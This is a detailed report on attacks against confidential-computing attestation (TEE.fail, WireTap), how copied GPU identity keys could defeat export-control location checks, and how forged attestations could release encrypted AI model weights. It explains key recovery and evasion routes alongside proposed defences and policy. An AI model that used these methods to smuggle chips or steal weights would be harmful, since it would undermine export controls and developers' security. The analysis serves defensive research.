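In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack that shows what happens when an attestation key leaks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they took an Intel CPU's key from the connection between the CPU and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

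Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang's team used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron to build an interposer for DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser, which captures digital signals on many wires at once.

The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel's confidential modes require at least eight memory modules. Chuang and colleagues got around this by modifying the operating system, which a server's owner controls. They worked out which addresses belonged to which module, then routed the data they wanted through the monitored channel. They also flushed the CPU's caches so that it would fetch the data from memory again, and controlled the protected program's progress closely enough to record at the right moments.

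Everything they recorded was encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt a block can still tell when it reappears, which is enough to recover the signing key from an elliptic-curve signature operation. Intel's earlier confidential mode for desktop processors did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers.

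To make such a signature, a program picks a new secret number k each time. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The program computes r from k alone, and then

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

Anyone who knows the k behind a single signature can therefore compute the private key. The program computes r by working through k a few bits at a time and looking up a prepared value for each group of bits. If it took four bits at a time, a 256-bit k would require 64 lookups in a table of 16 values. The researchers built a dictionary of how each value in the table looks when encrypted, then matched each lookup against it to recover k piece by piece.

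Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key of an Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave. The key does much the same job as a GPU's identity key. Intel certifies it for each CPU, and it certifies the attestation keys that sign reports. They used it to certify an attestation key of their own, then signed whatever reports they liked for both of Intel's confidential modes. SGX, the older mode, protects single programs, and TDX protects whole virtual machines. The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date.

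A copied GPU identity key would be used in the same two steps, so TEE.fail is good evidence that verifiers accept such forgeries. TEE.fail fooled real systems, including BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, where a dishonest operator could have read secrets and traded ahead of users undetected. The result was narrower on AMD's newest server processors, where TEE.fail extracted keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

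TEE.fail built on WireTap, an attack that had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap also cost less than $1,000 and recovered a signing key in under 45 minutes, and Intel's verification software accepted the forged SGX reports. The researchers joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret seed that this privacy depends on. Battering RAM, another DDR4 attack from the same period, uses an interposer that redirects memory accesses instead of just recording them.

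### A GPU attestation from another computer

Confidential computing on a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to run NVIDIA's driver and collect the GPU's attestation report. Chuang and colleagues used their forged CPU reports to pass off an unprotected machine as a confidential one. When a customer asked for proof of a confidential GPU, they supplied a report from a GPU in a different computer.

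That attestation was genuine, but it didn't show which computer the GPU was in. Normally the customer can rely on the software in the confidential virtual machine to fetch the report from the GPU it is using. Here the attackers controlled that software. They demonstrated this with two applications built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

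Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections of all three chipmakers. That is accurate about the effect on customers, but the attack did not read a GPU's fuses or extract any GPU key. The GPU's identity key stays on the chip, where an interposer on the CPU's memory could not have reached it, so TEE.fail provides no evidence of how hard that key is to extract.

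An attacker who wants a customer's data may not need to copy a GPU's identity key. They can attack the CPU for under $1,000 and use a signature from an uncompromised GPU. But this requires a real GPU that keeps responding, and the attacker cannot make it report false measurements. A copied identity key would remove both restrictions.

### Replies and fixes

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. SecurityWeek notes in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that both companies had also taken this position on WireTap and Battering RAM.

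NVIDIA's threat model has a gap. The company says it aims to prevent interposers on DDR memory from leaking data or code, but it relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and neither promises to stop an interposer. NVIDIA does not appear to have released a fix of its own, and it cannot repair the CPU's memory encryption. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update either.

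The industry has since worked on checking the CPU and GPU together. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes a standard format for the combined result. The scheme assumes the set of components stays fixed after attestation, so the machine has to prevent anyone from plugging in a different GPU.

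A combined check of the CPU and GPU makes it harder to swap GPUs in an honest machine. It is much less useful against TEE.fail, because software on the CPU side gathers the evidence, and the attacker can forge the signature used to verify that software. A stronger fix would have the GPU sign a statement of which CPU it is connected to, since the GPU's key has not leaked. Nertney (2026), an NVIDIA architect and co-author of the company's white paper, still lists binding separate components together against "relay and substitution attacks" as a problem the industry has to solve.

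Chuang and colleagues suggest avoiding deterministic encryption in future processors. For existing ones, they suggest accepting only machines in places known to be secure, or only CPUs on an approved list. Several blockchain projects are now introducing such checks. An approved list is reliable only if nobody copied the listed CPUs' keys before their servers reached the secure building, because copied keys still work afterwards.

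## Location verification when the identity key can be copied

A server can estimate how far away a GPU is by timing its reply to a signed challenge. This measures the distance to whichever computer holds the GPU's key, which is the GPU itself as long as the key cannot leave the chip. But a smuggler who copied the key without damaging the GPU could move the GPU to a prohibited country and leave behind a computer that answers with the copied key.

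### Timing the reply

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne describe how to verify a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places. They advise against relying on GPS, because its signals may not reach inside a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

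Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a time t passes between challenge and reply and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

d ≤ vt/2,

because the signal covers the distance twice. A reply after 10 ms puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, since cables take detours, routers add delay and the chip needs time to compute the signature. The landmark cannot separate these delays from travel time, so every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 km.

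IAPS applied this to measured delays between data centres, with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 ms each way, so the sender must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, so the sender could be up to 4,848 km away. From this delay, a regulator could tell only that the chip might be in China.

A fast reply proves that the key is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the owner can always add delay. IAPS therefore suggests setting a fixed time limit and further investigating any chip that misses it.

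An owner might also try to make replies faster. IAPS worries about dark fibre, spare cable that anyone can lease and that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. Dark fibre can fool a system that estimates a chip's position from typical internet delays, but it cannot carry signals faster than the speed of light in fibre. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a straight cable would need 6.8 ms each way, well over the 4.665 ms from Tokyo.

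A radio or laser link would be faster than fibre because its signals travel at nearly the full speed of light. In principle, it could cover the distance in about 4.5 ms, just fast enough to pass for the chip in Tokyo. IAPS doubts that this is practical, since switching between fibre and radio or laser at each end adds delay. The landmark could allow for such a link by using the vacuum speed in the formula, but then the circle around Osaka would grow to 1,400 km and include Shanghai, and the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the test. IAPS expects honest owners to fail often under the stricter formula, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

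Landmarks need to be especially close to chips near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, which changes the round trip by only 1 ms. In 2024 IAPS thought that a few dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which even at the high end is less than the price of 500 H100s.

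### What a copied key changes

IAPS states that location verification assumes the chip can keep its secret key from its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security issue for location checks.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 GPUs for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, copies their keys onto an ordinary server there and ships the GPUs to Shanghai. When a nearby landmark sends a challenge to any of the GPUs, the server answers within a few milliseconds with a valid signature. Adding landmarks would not help, because the copied keys are in Kuala Lumpur. Without the copies, the company would have to forward each challenge to Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, which would add at least 37 ms to the reply.

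This attack only works if the GPUs survive the copying, however. If the company destroys a GPU by reading its fuses with an ion beam, it can use the copied key to respond from Kuala Lumpur, but it no longer has that GPU to run in Shanghai. It also can't use the key to stand in for a different GPU, because the landmark requires a response from each one. If the company destroys ten GPUs to copy their keys, the other 990 still have to respond with their own keys.

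A destructive readout would at most let an owner pretend that a dead GPU still works, which is of little use to a smuggler. It is more useful to move a working GPU and report that it has failed, which does not require the key. A regulator can guard against this by asking to see the failed unit.

A smuggler therefore needs a method that leaves the chip working, such as a fault attack or a laser readout, and has to repeat it on every GPU. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that timing checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that they are a powerful deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

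The strength of the deterrent depends on how long each extraction takes. If each takes a working day, 10,000 GPUs would again occupy 40 people for a year. If each takes ten minutes, one person could finish in about ten months, and the labour would add very little to the price of the GPUs. Fault attacks on other processors have been cheap to repeat once worked out, so the number of chips may not deter attackers if a fault can expose each GPU's key.

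### What a verifier could notice

NVIDIA might notice the same identity appearing in both Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, but only if someone used a moved GPU for a job that requires attestation. A careful smuggler would stop the GPUs from contacting NVIDIA, and they could still train models.

Electricity use is harder to fake. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them at full load use about 700 kilowatts, while a server that only signs challenges uses a few hundred watts. A regulator who could see the data centre's electricity bill would notice the difference, unless the smuggler was running something else there. The smuggler could also have the server report that the GPUs are idle, though 1,000 idle GPUs would look suspicious too.

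Discovering the smuggled GPUs would not disable them, since they can still run ordinary software after their certificates are revoked. IAPS mentions chips that shut down unless somebody can verify their location. A copied key would defeat a simple version of this scheme, because the server in Kuala Lumpur could use it to pass the check and then forward the resulting permission to the GPUs in Shanghai.

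### Identifying GPUs without a key

Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by its physical differences from other GPUs, which are harder to copy than an identity key. A GPU does its calculations in units called streaming multiprocessors, of which an H200 has 132. Their program starts one thread on each unit, and every thread tries to be the first to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads shows its place in the order. Small manufacturing differences affect this order, so it varies from one GPU to another. The program runs many rounds, and the combined results form the GPU's fingerprint.

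An owner could record a fixed fingerprint and replay it. The program therefore takes a seed, a number from the verifier that determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many secret seeds and store the results. A landmark would later send one of these seeds, compare the reply with the stored result and never use that seed again.

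Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed they treated eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. The closest match in the record belonged to the right GPU for 98.8% of single runs, compared with about 4% for random guessing. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, it was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

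The timing is much less encouraging. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark must subtract from the reply time to get the signal's travel time. An owner who makes the program run 1% faster gains 29 ms, enough to hide another 200 km/ms × 29 ms / 2 = 2,900 km. A speed-up of about 0.5% would hide the distance between Osaka and Shanghai. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might overclock the GPU or optimise the program. They add that the owner can also hide extra distance in any natural variation in the running time, but they don't report how much it varied in their tests.

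Using the fingerprint only for identity and a signed challenge only for timing would fail against a copied key. The server in Kuala Lumpur would answer the timed challenge itself and forward the fingerprint request to the GPU in Shanghai. The extra 40 ms would not be noticeable on top of the 2.9 seconds the fingerprint program already takes. The same reply therefore has to prove both identity and distance, which requires a much shorter program. For a 1% speed-up to hide no more than 100 km, the program could run for only 100 ms, about a thirtieth of its present length. Nobody has shown that a program this short can still tell GPUs apart.

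Registration would also take almost 12 hours of running time per GPU before its sale, assuming one check a day for five years (1,825 seeds) and eight stored runs per seed, as in the test. This is acceptable for a $30,000 machine, but checks from several landmarks a day would multiply that time.

Tee and Happel call their program a proof of concept and say it still needs tests on many more GPUs and seeds, and checks that the fingerprints stay the same after transport, after a restart, at different temperatures and as the GPU ages. Showing that the method is secure is harder, because it fails if an owner can simulate the GPU well enough to predict its answers, and an owner can run the program as often as they like to gather data for a simulation. NVIDIA keeps the inner workings of its GPUs secret, so Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed theory of what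 produces the differences. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who has defeated one cannot be sure of defeating the next.

Happel works for TamperSec, which can sell more of its enclosures if people accept the paper's premise that owners can extract keys. However, fingerprinting would compete with those enclosures. Tee did the work on a research fellowship. Happel and Tee published their code and data, so others can check the accuracy figures.

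*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also combines a fingerprint with a distance measurement. Its program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. The resulting map hardly changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU.

The location test used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that responded, one was excluded because its reported position was physically impossible. Measurements from the other 168 placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which puts the chip at most 79 km away from it. In another test with 30 landmarks, none of them close, the tightest distance limit from any landmark was 3,168 km, and the method could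 not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik.

These results show what a dense network of landmarks can do, but they don't solve the copied-key problem. The measuring devices timed replies from the host computer's network port, and the GPU played no part in those replies. A dishonest provider could leave the host in place and forward the fingerprint program to a GPU elsewhere. The map is also the same every time, so a provider who had recorded it could probably replay it. Alpay and Alpay compared the identities of only two GPUs, which were different models, so the test of 24 identical H200s is better evidence that fingerprints can tell GPUs apart.

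### The Chip Security Act

The demand for location checks comes mainly from US export controls. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. According to Transformer, the bill called for tracking the location of exported AI chips without specifying how, and gave companies 180 days to comply. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the processors already contain the key that location checks need. Adding the checks would therefore require new firmware but no new chip.

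In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby group TechNet and other industry bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first, and warned that the law might cost too much and still miss its goals. NVIDIA feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its chips. Chinese regulators were already questioning the company about hidden access.

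Key copying is one way the law could miss its goals, so the industry's demand for a technical review has some merit. But without any location check, a smuggler needs only false paperwork and a freight company. A check that forces the smuggler to extract a key from every GPU, using an attack nobody has yet shown in public, is considerably better than having no check.

The committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. News outlets disagree about what it requires. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), citing the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes it as a requirement to verify the location of advanced AI chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a lighter measure, under which companies must strengthen their checks and report diverted chips but need not build in location tracking or remote shutdown. It says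 their existing security practices can count towards compliance. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the reporting rules. If that account is right, a company might comply without timing replies to verify a chip's location.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill also included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final bill. Eastland reported that it had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

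### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

By November 2026, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence service if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA had introduced the service in 2025. It was voluntary for other customers, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive everyone's location data. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States. CBS News reported that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

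TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The location method is less clear. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official described a feature in December 2025 that would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on *The Register*, adds that the data, including power use, temperature and network delay, carries a signature based on the certificate each GPU receives at manufacture. If that description is accurate, anyone with a copied identity key could sign false readings and a false location.

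The description also does not specify who measures the delay, which could matter more than the key. If the program on the customer's server measures it and the GPU only signs the result, the customer could change the number before the GPU signs it, without copying the key. If NVIDIA's server sends the challenge and times the reply itself, the customer would need a copied key.

Faking a report from an older GPU may not even require a forged signature. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but TecnoAndroid lists cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Without attestation, nothing ties a report to a particular chip. NVIDIA has not said how many of the 100,000 GPUs are Hoppers.

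NVIDIA does not appear to have published anything about how Fleet Intelligence would withstand a copied key. The company has not said whether it checks for the same identity appearing in two places, or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. NVIDIA does plan to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and it would be harder to deceive inspectors with a copied key.

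### Inspecting the site

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of location checks. According to the summary on CSET's export controls page, the two best methods are timed replies and physical inspections, and timed replies are more cost-effective. The study concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections.

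Inspecting a small number of GPUs can be enough because a smuggler who goes to the trouble of copying keys will want to move many GPUs. Suppose a tenth of a site's GPUs are missing and an inspector asks to see 30 chosen at random from those that should be there. The chance that all 30 are present is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector will discover the fraud about 96% of the time. This is true whether the site should have 1,000 GPUs or 100,000. If only one GPU in a hundred is missing, the same inspection detects the fraud about 26% of the time.

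The calculation assumes that the inspector is honest and can recognise a real GPU. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) describes a case in which smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of helping smugglers, and local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep the customer, often do the inspections.

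An inspector could ask each server to sign a challenge, which would expose an ordinary dummy but not one with a copied key. Fingerprinting would be more useful here than in remote checks, because the inspector is next to the machine. The inspector could disconnect the server from the network, so that it can't forward the request to a GPU abroad, and run Tee and Happel's program. The 2.9 seconds would not matter, because the inspector does not need to measure the server's distance.

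## Encrypted model weights and the release of their keys

A company that stores encrypted weights in someone else's data centre uses attestation to decide when to release the decryption key. If a forged attestation deceives the company once, the thief can copy the weights and the company cannot get them back. A weight thief may therefore need only one GPU's key, and only once, while a smuggler hiding moved GPUs has to copy every GPU's key and keep answering challenges for years.

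AI developers usually protect their weights by keeping them on servers they control and selling access over the network. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a reference design for confidential computing explains that some would ship the weights instead because customers with sensitive data want to run the model on their own machines. In April 2026 Google was previewing its Gemini models for customers' own sites, running on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI also use its technology to protect weights on customers' premises.

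### From the owner's files to the GPU

The owner of the weights encrypts them with a symmetric key, the weight key, and stores that key in a key service, which releases keys under conditions the owner sets. The owner also builds and signs the software that will load the model, because any program that can decrypt the weights could also leak them. The encrypted files can then sit on ordinary disks at the customer's site.

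In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the data centre's operator starts a confidential virtual machine (VM) from the owner's software. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the VM replies with evidence from the CPU and GPU and measurements of its own software, all tied to that number. If the evidence satisfies the owner's policy, the key service sends the weight key into the VM.

The operator controls the network and could intercept the key on its way to the VM. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a defense. The VM creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The key service encrypts the weight key with that public key, so only the VM can decrypt it.

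The VM then decrypts the weights in CPU memory, re-encrypts them with a session key it shares with the GPU, and sends them across the PCIe link. The GPU decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory. The table shows where the secrecy of the weights depends on a fused key.

| Stage | What keeps the weights secret | Fused key behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the operator's disks | Encryption under the weight key | None |
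| Attestation | Signatures from the CPU and the GPU | The CPU's root key and the GPU's identity key |
| Release of the weight key | Encryption to the VM's temporary public key | The CPU's root key, which vouches for the temporary key |
| Decryption in CPU memory | Memory encryption under a temporary key | None |
| Transfer to the GPU | Encryption under a session key | The GPU's identity key, which shows who is at the other end |
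| Use in GPU memory | Access control | None |

The fused keys matter because they determine who receives the weight key, which is not stored in a fuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the service provider to guarantee that the private key of the hardware root of trust has not leaked. A cloud company cannot easily guarantee this for a chip it did not design, and its guarantee is worthless if the company is the suspected thief.

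### Why one forged attestation is enough

An attacker can forge either half of the evidence. TEE.fail showed that a forged CPU attestation can pass verification alongside a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A key service that accepted this combination would send the weight key to the attacker.

An attacker who has copied a GPU's identity key can put an impostor device on the PCIe link without attacking the CPU, as in the attack on customers' data described earlier. The VM is genuine and runs the owner's approved software, so the key service releases the weight key to it. The VM then decrypts the weights and sends them to the impostor, so the attacker gets the weights without learning the key.

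Large models make the attack somewhat harder. The weights of a leading model take up on the order of a terabyte, while the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the software spreads the weights over several GPUs. A single impostor GPU would receive only its share. On a server with eight GPUs, the attacker might have to restart the VM eight times, with the impostor in a different position each time, or copy eight keys.

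Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the weight key and the CPU just passes on encrypted data. This removes the need to trust the CPU. But someone with a copied GPU identity key could then get the weight key itself with a single request, and the number of GPUs would no longer matter.

Either way, the attacker no longer needs the GPU after copying its key. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so the GPU should not have to attest again. Destructive readout is therefore sufficient for stealing weights, although it is nearly useless to a smuggler.

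The attack also makes financial sense for a thief. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* values the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who ruined 100 GPUs at $30,000 each while learning to read the fuses would have spent $3 million on hardware, or 1% of the cost of a $300 million model. The weights lose value as better models appear, which reduces the payoff of an attack that takes two years to develop.

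IAPS points out that model weights are protected partly by their size, because a terabyte is difficult to smuggle out of a data centre unnoticed. This helps a developer who guards its own building and watches the outgoing traffic, but not one who has already delivered the encrypted weights to a customer. The customer then needs only the key, which is 32 bytes long if the owner used 256-bit encryption.

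Revoking the GPU's certificate makes the key service refuse the GPU's next request, but it has no effect on weights that the attacker has already decrypted. Those weights are now ordinary files that anyone can copy and run on any suitable computer, without attestation. Changing the weight key does not help either, because the attacker no longer needs a key.

### Session keys and storage keys

How much a fused key can unlock depends on whether the system uses it to prove an identity or to encrypt stored data. NVIDIA's GPUs use it to prove an identity. The GPU and the driver in the VM agree on their session key by a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, the GPU picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, where g and p are public. The driver picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get

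gᵃᵇ mod p.

An eavesdropper sees both messages but cannot feasibly compute this result from them. The GPU uses its identity key only to show that gᵃ came from it, and both sides destroy the temporary keys when the session ends.

If an attacker records a session in January and reads the GPU's fuses in June, they still cannot decrypt the recording, because the fuses contain neither a nor b. From June on, however, the attacker can impersonate the GPU in new sessions.

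The weights may still be at risk even if the recording is not. The files on the operator's disks are encrypted with the weight key, which can stay the same through many sessions. An attacker who copied those files in January can forge an attestation in June, obtain the key and decrypt the copy, unless the owner has already deleted that key from the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights until they find a way to decrypt them, and advise against protecting too many copies with one key.

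The alternative is to lock the weights directly under a key that the chip derives from its fuses. The chip could compute a storage key

K = H(s, label),

where s is the fused secret, the label is a fixed public text that names the purpose, and H is a hash function. The chip gets the same K every time it starts, without asking anyone. This would suit a machine that has to work without a network connection. NVIDIA's Jetson computers and the RP2350 already rely on fused keys to decrypt their software.

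Anyone who reads s can compute K and decrypt every copy of the weights that the owner ever encrypted for that chip, including backups on discarded disks. The attacker sends no request that a key service could log or refuse, and revoking the chip's certificate has no effect because no one checks it. Giving each chip a different K does not protect the model, because all the chips hold the same weights and the attacker needs only one copy.

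None of the data-centre designs that NVIDIA and Anthropic have published seems to derive the weight key from fuses, but one recommendation could push designers towards doing so. For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research institute RAND to generate the weight key inside the TEE and keep it there. A VM loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so to recover the key after a restart, the TEE needs lasting storage or a secret that it can reproduce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead suggest a VM that never switches off. A fuse-derived key would be more convenient, but anyone who could read the fuses could decrypt the weights.

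A designer could make the chip obtain a second secret from the key service before it can compute K. The service could then log requests and refuse revoked chips. But an attacker who finds the identity key in the same fuses can forge an attestation and obtain the second secret too.

### Unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory

The GPU can calculate only with decrypted weights. It keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Confidential VMs encrypt what they store in the CPU's memory, but an H100 does not encrypt its HBM. According to Gu and colleagues, a firewall inside the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory. The GPU also wipes leftover data before the operator can assign the GPU to another VM. These protections are enough only if nobody opens the package, and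 the threat model assumes that opening it is impractical.

An attacker who tapped the connection between the processor and the HBM could read the weights without any key. This would be much harder than TEE.fail, which tapped memory modules that plug into sockets, because HBM connects to the processor through thousands of tiny contacts inside the package, each carrying only a small part of the data. The GPU would also have to keep running, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold boot attacks, in which someone reads the memory just after shutdown, among the risks to confidential inference, but an attacker would struggle to reach stacks sealed in a package in time. Fuses keep their contents without power, so an attacker trying to read a key from them has no such time limit.

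A fault attack may be the cheaper way to get the same data. If a glitch could switch off the firewall, the host computer might read the weights over PCIe with the package still closed. No one appears to have demonstrated this publicly.

In NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper, data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the company's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this data, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in the 2025 update of their white paper. The white paper also refers in passing to keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, but it does not describe any encryption of the HBM. This remark is weak evidence that Blackwell encrypts its HBM, because it also covers Hopper, which Gu and colleagues say does not encrypt this memory.

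NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from March 2026, describes AI workloads on Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted". For Hopper, this can hardly refer to the HBM if Gu and colleagues are right, so it probably refers to CPU memory. The *Security Model* of the AI developer Cohere is more careful, stating that the hardware encrypts CPU memory while the GPU "runs in confidential-computing mode".

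It is unclear whether Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, encrypts its HBM. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs encrypts every bus. That could include the connection to the HBM, but it more likely means the links between separate chips. NVIDIA says that the rack protects GPU memory, which would also be true if a firewall blocked access to unencrypted memory. Until the company is more specific, the owner of the weights should assume that the weights are as exposed inside a Rubin package as inside an H100.

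### Guarded buildings

AI companies are fairly open about the physical attacks that these designs do not cover. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not see weights or keys "through normal platform control", and lists side channels and physical attack among the threats the design does not protect against. Cohere, whose service uses the same kind of hardware to hide customers' prompts, lists similar remaining risks, including power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive chip probing.

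Stopping an attacker who has a laboratory therefore depends on the building's security. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to secure servers. These measures work against outsiders and dishonest employees. But when a developer ships weights to a customer's own site, the customer employs the guards. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

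NVIDIA now also offers Confidential Bare Metal, a mode in which an AI developer runs and verifies dedicated machines at someone else's site. The developer controls the software, and NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. But the provider's staff still have physical access to the machines, so the developer has to trust them not to remove a GPU and open it.

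The key service also needs a safe location. In NVIDIA's flow, the model's owner loads the weight key into a key service on the operator's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the service's host can decrypt the weights if anyone but the model's owner controls the service and only software policies protect it. A hardware security module that erases its keys when someone opens it would be safer, and NVIDIA's design allows for one. In October 2026, the AI cloud company CoreWeave announced a different arrangement, in which customers keep their keys in systems they already run, and those systems can require valid attestation before releasing the keys. This keeps the weight key away from the operator until release, but the decision to release it still depends on the fused keys.

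### Limits on which machines may ask

A key service can also restrict which machines can receive keys. The example policy in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* checks the CPU's security version and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values. Those values are the same for every GPU of a given model with the same firmware. If an owner checked nothing else, a forger could use the identity key from any such GPU, including one bought second-hand. In NVIDIA's flow, the key service also confirms the requester's identity, but a dishonest operator already has the credentials to pass that check.

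A list of approved machines would make the second-hand GPU useless. Apple has described one of the most thorough arrangements of this kind. In June 2026 it announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles its devices' more demanding AI requests, to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Google Cloud says that its own Titan security chip provides a root of trust alongside the protections in Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. A thief who had copied a key from one vendor's chip would still need a key from another vendor's.

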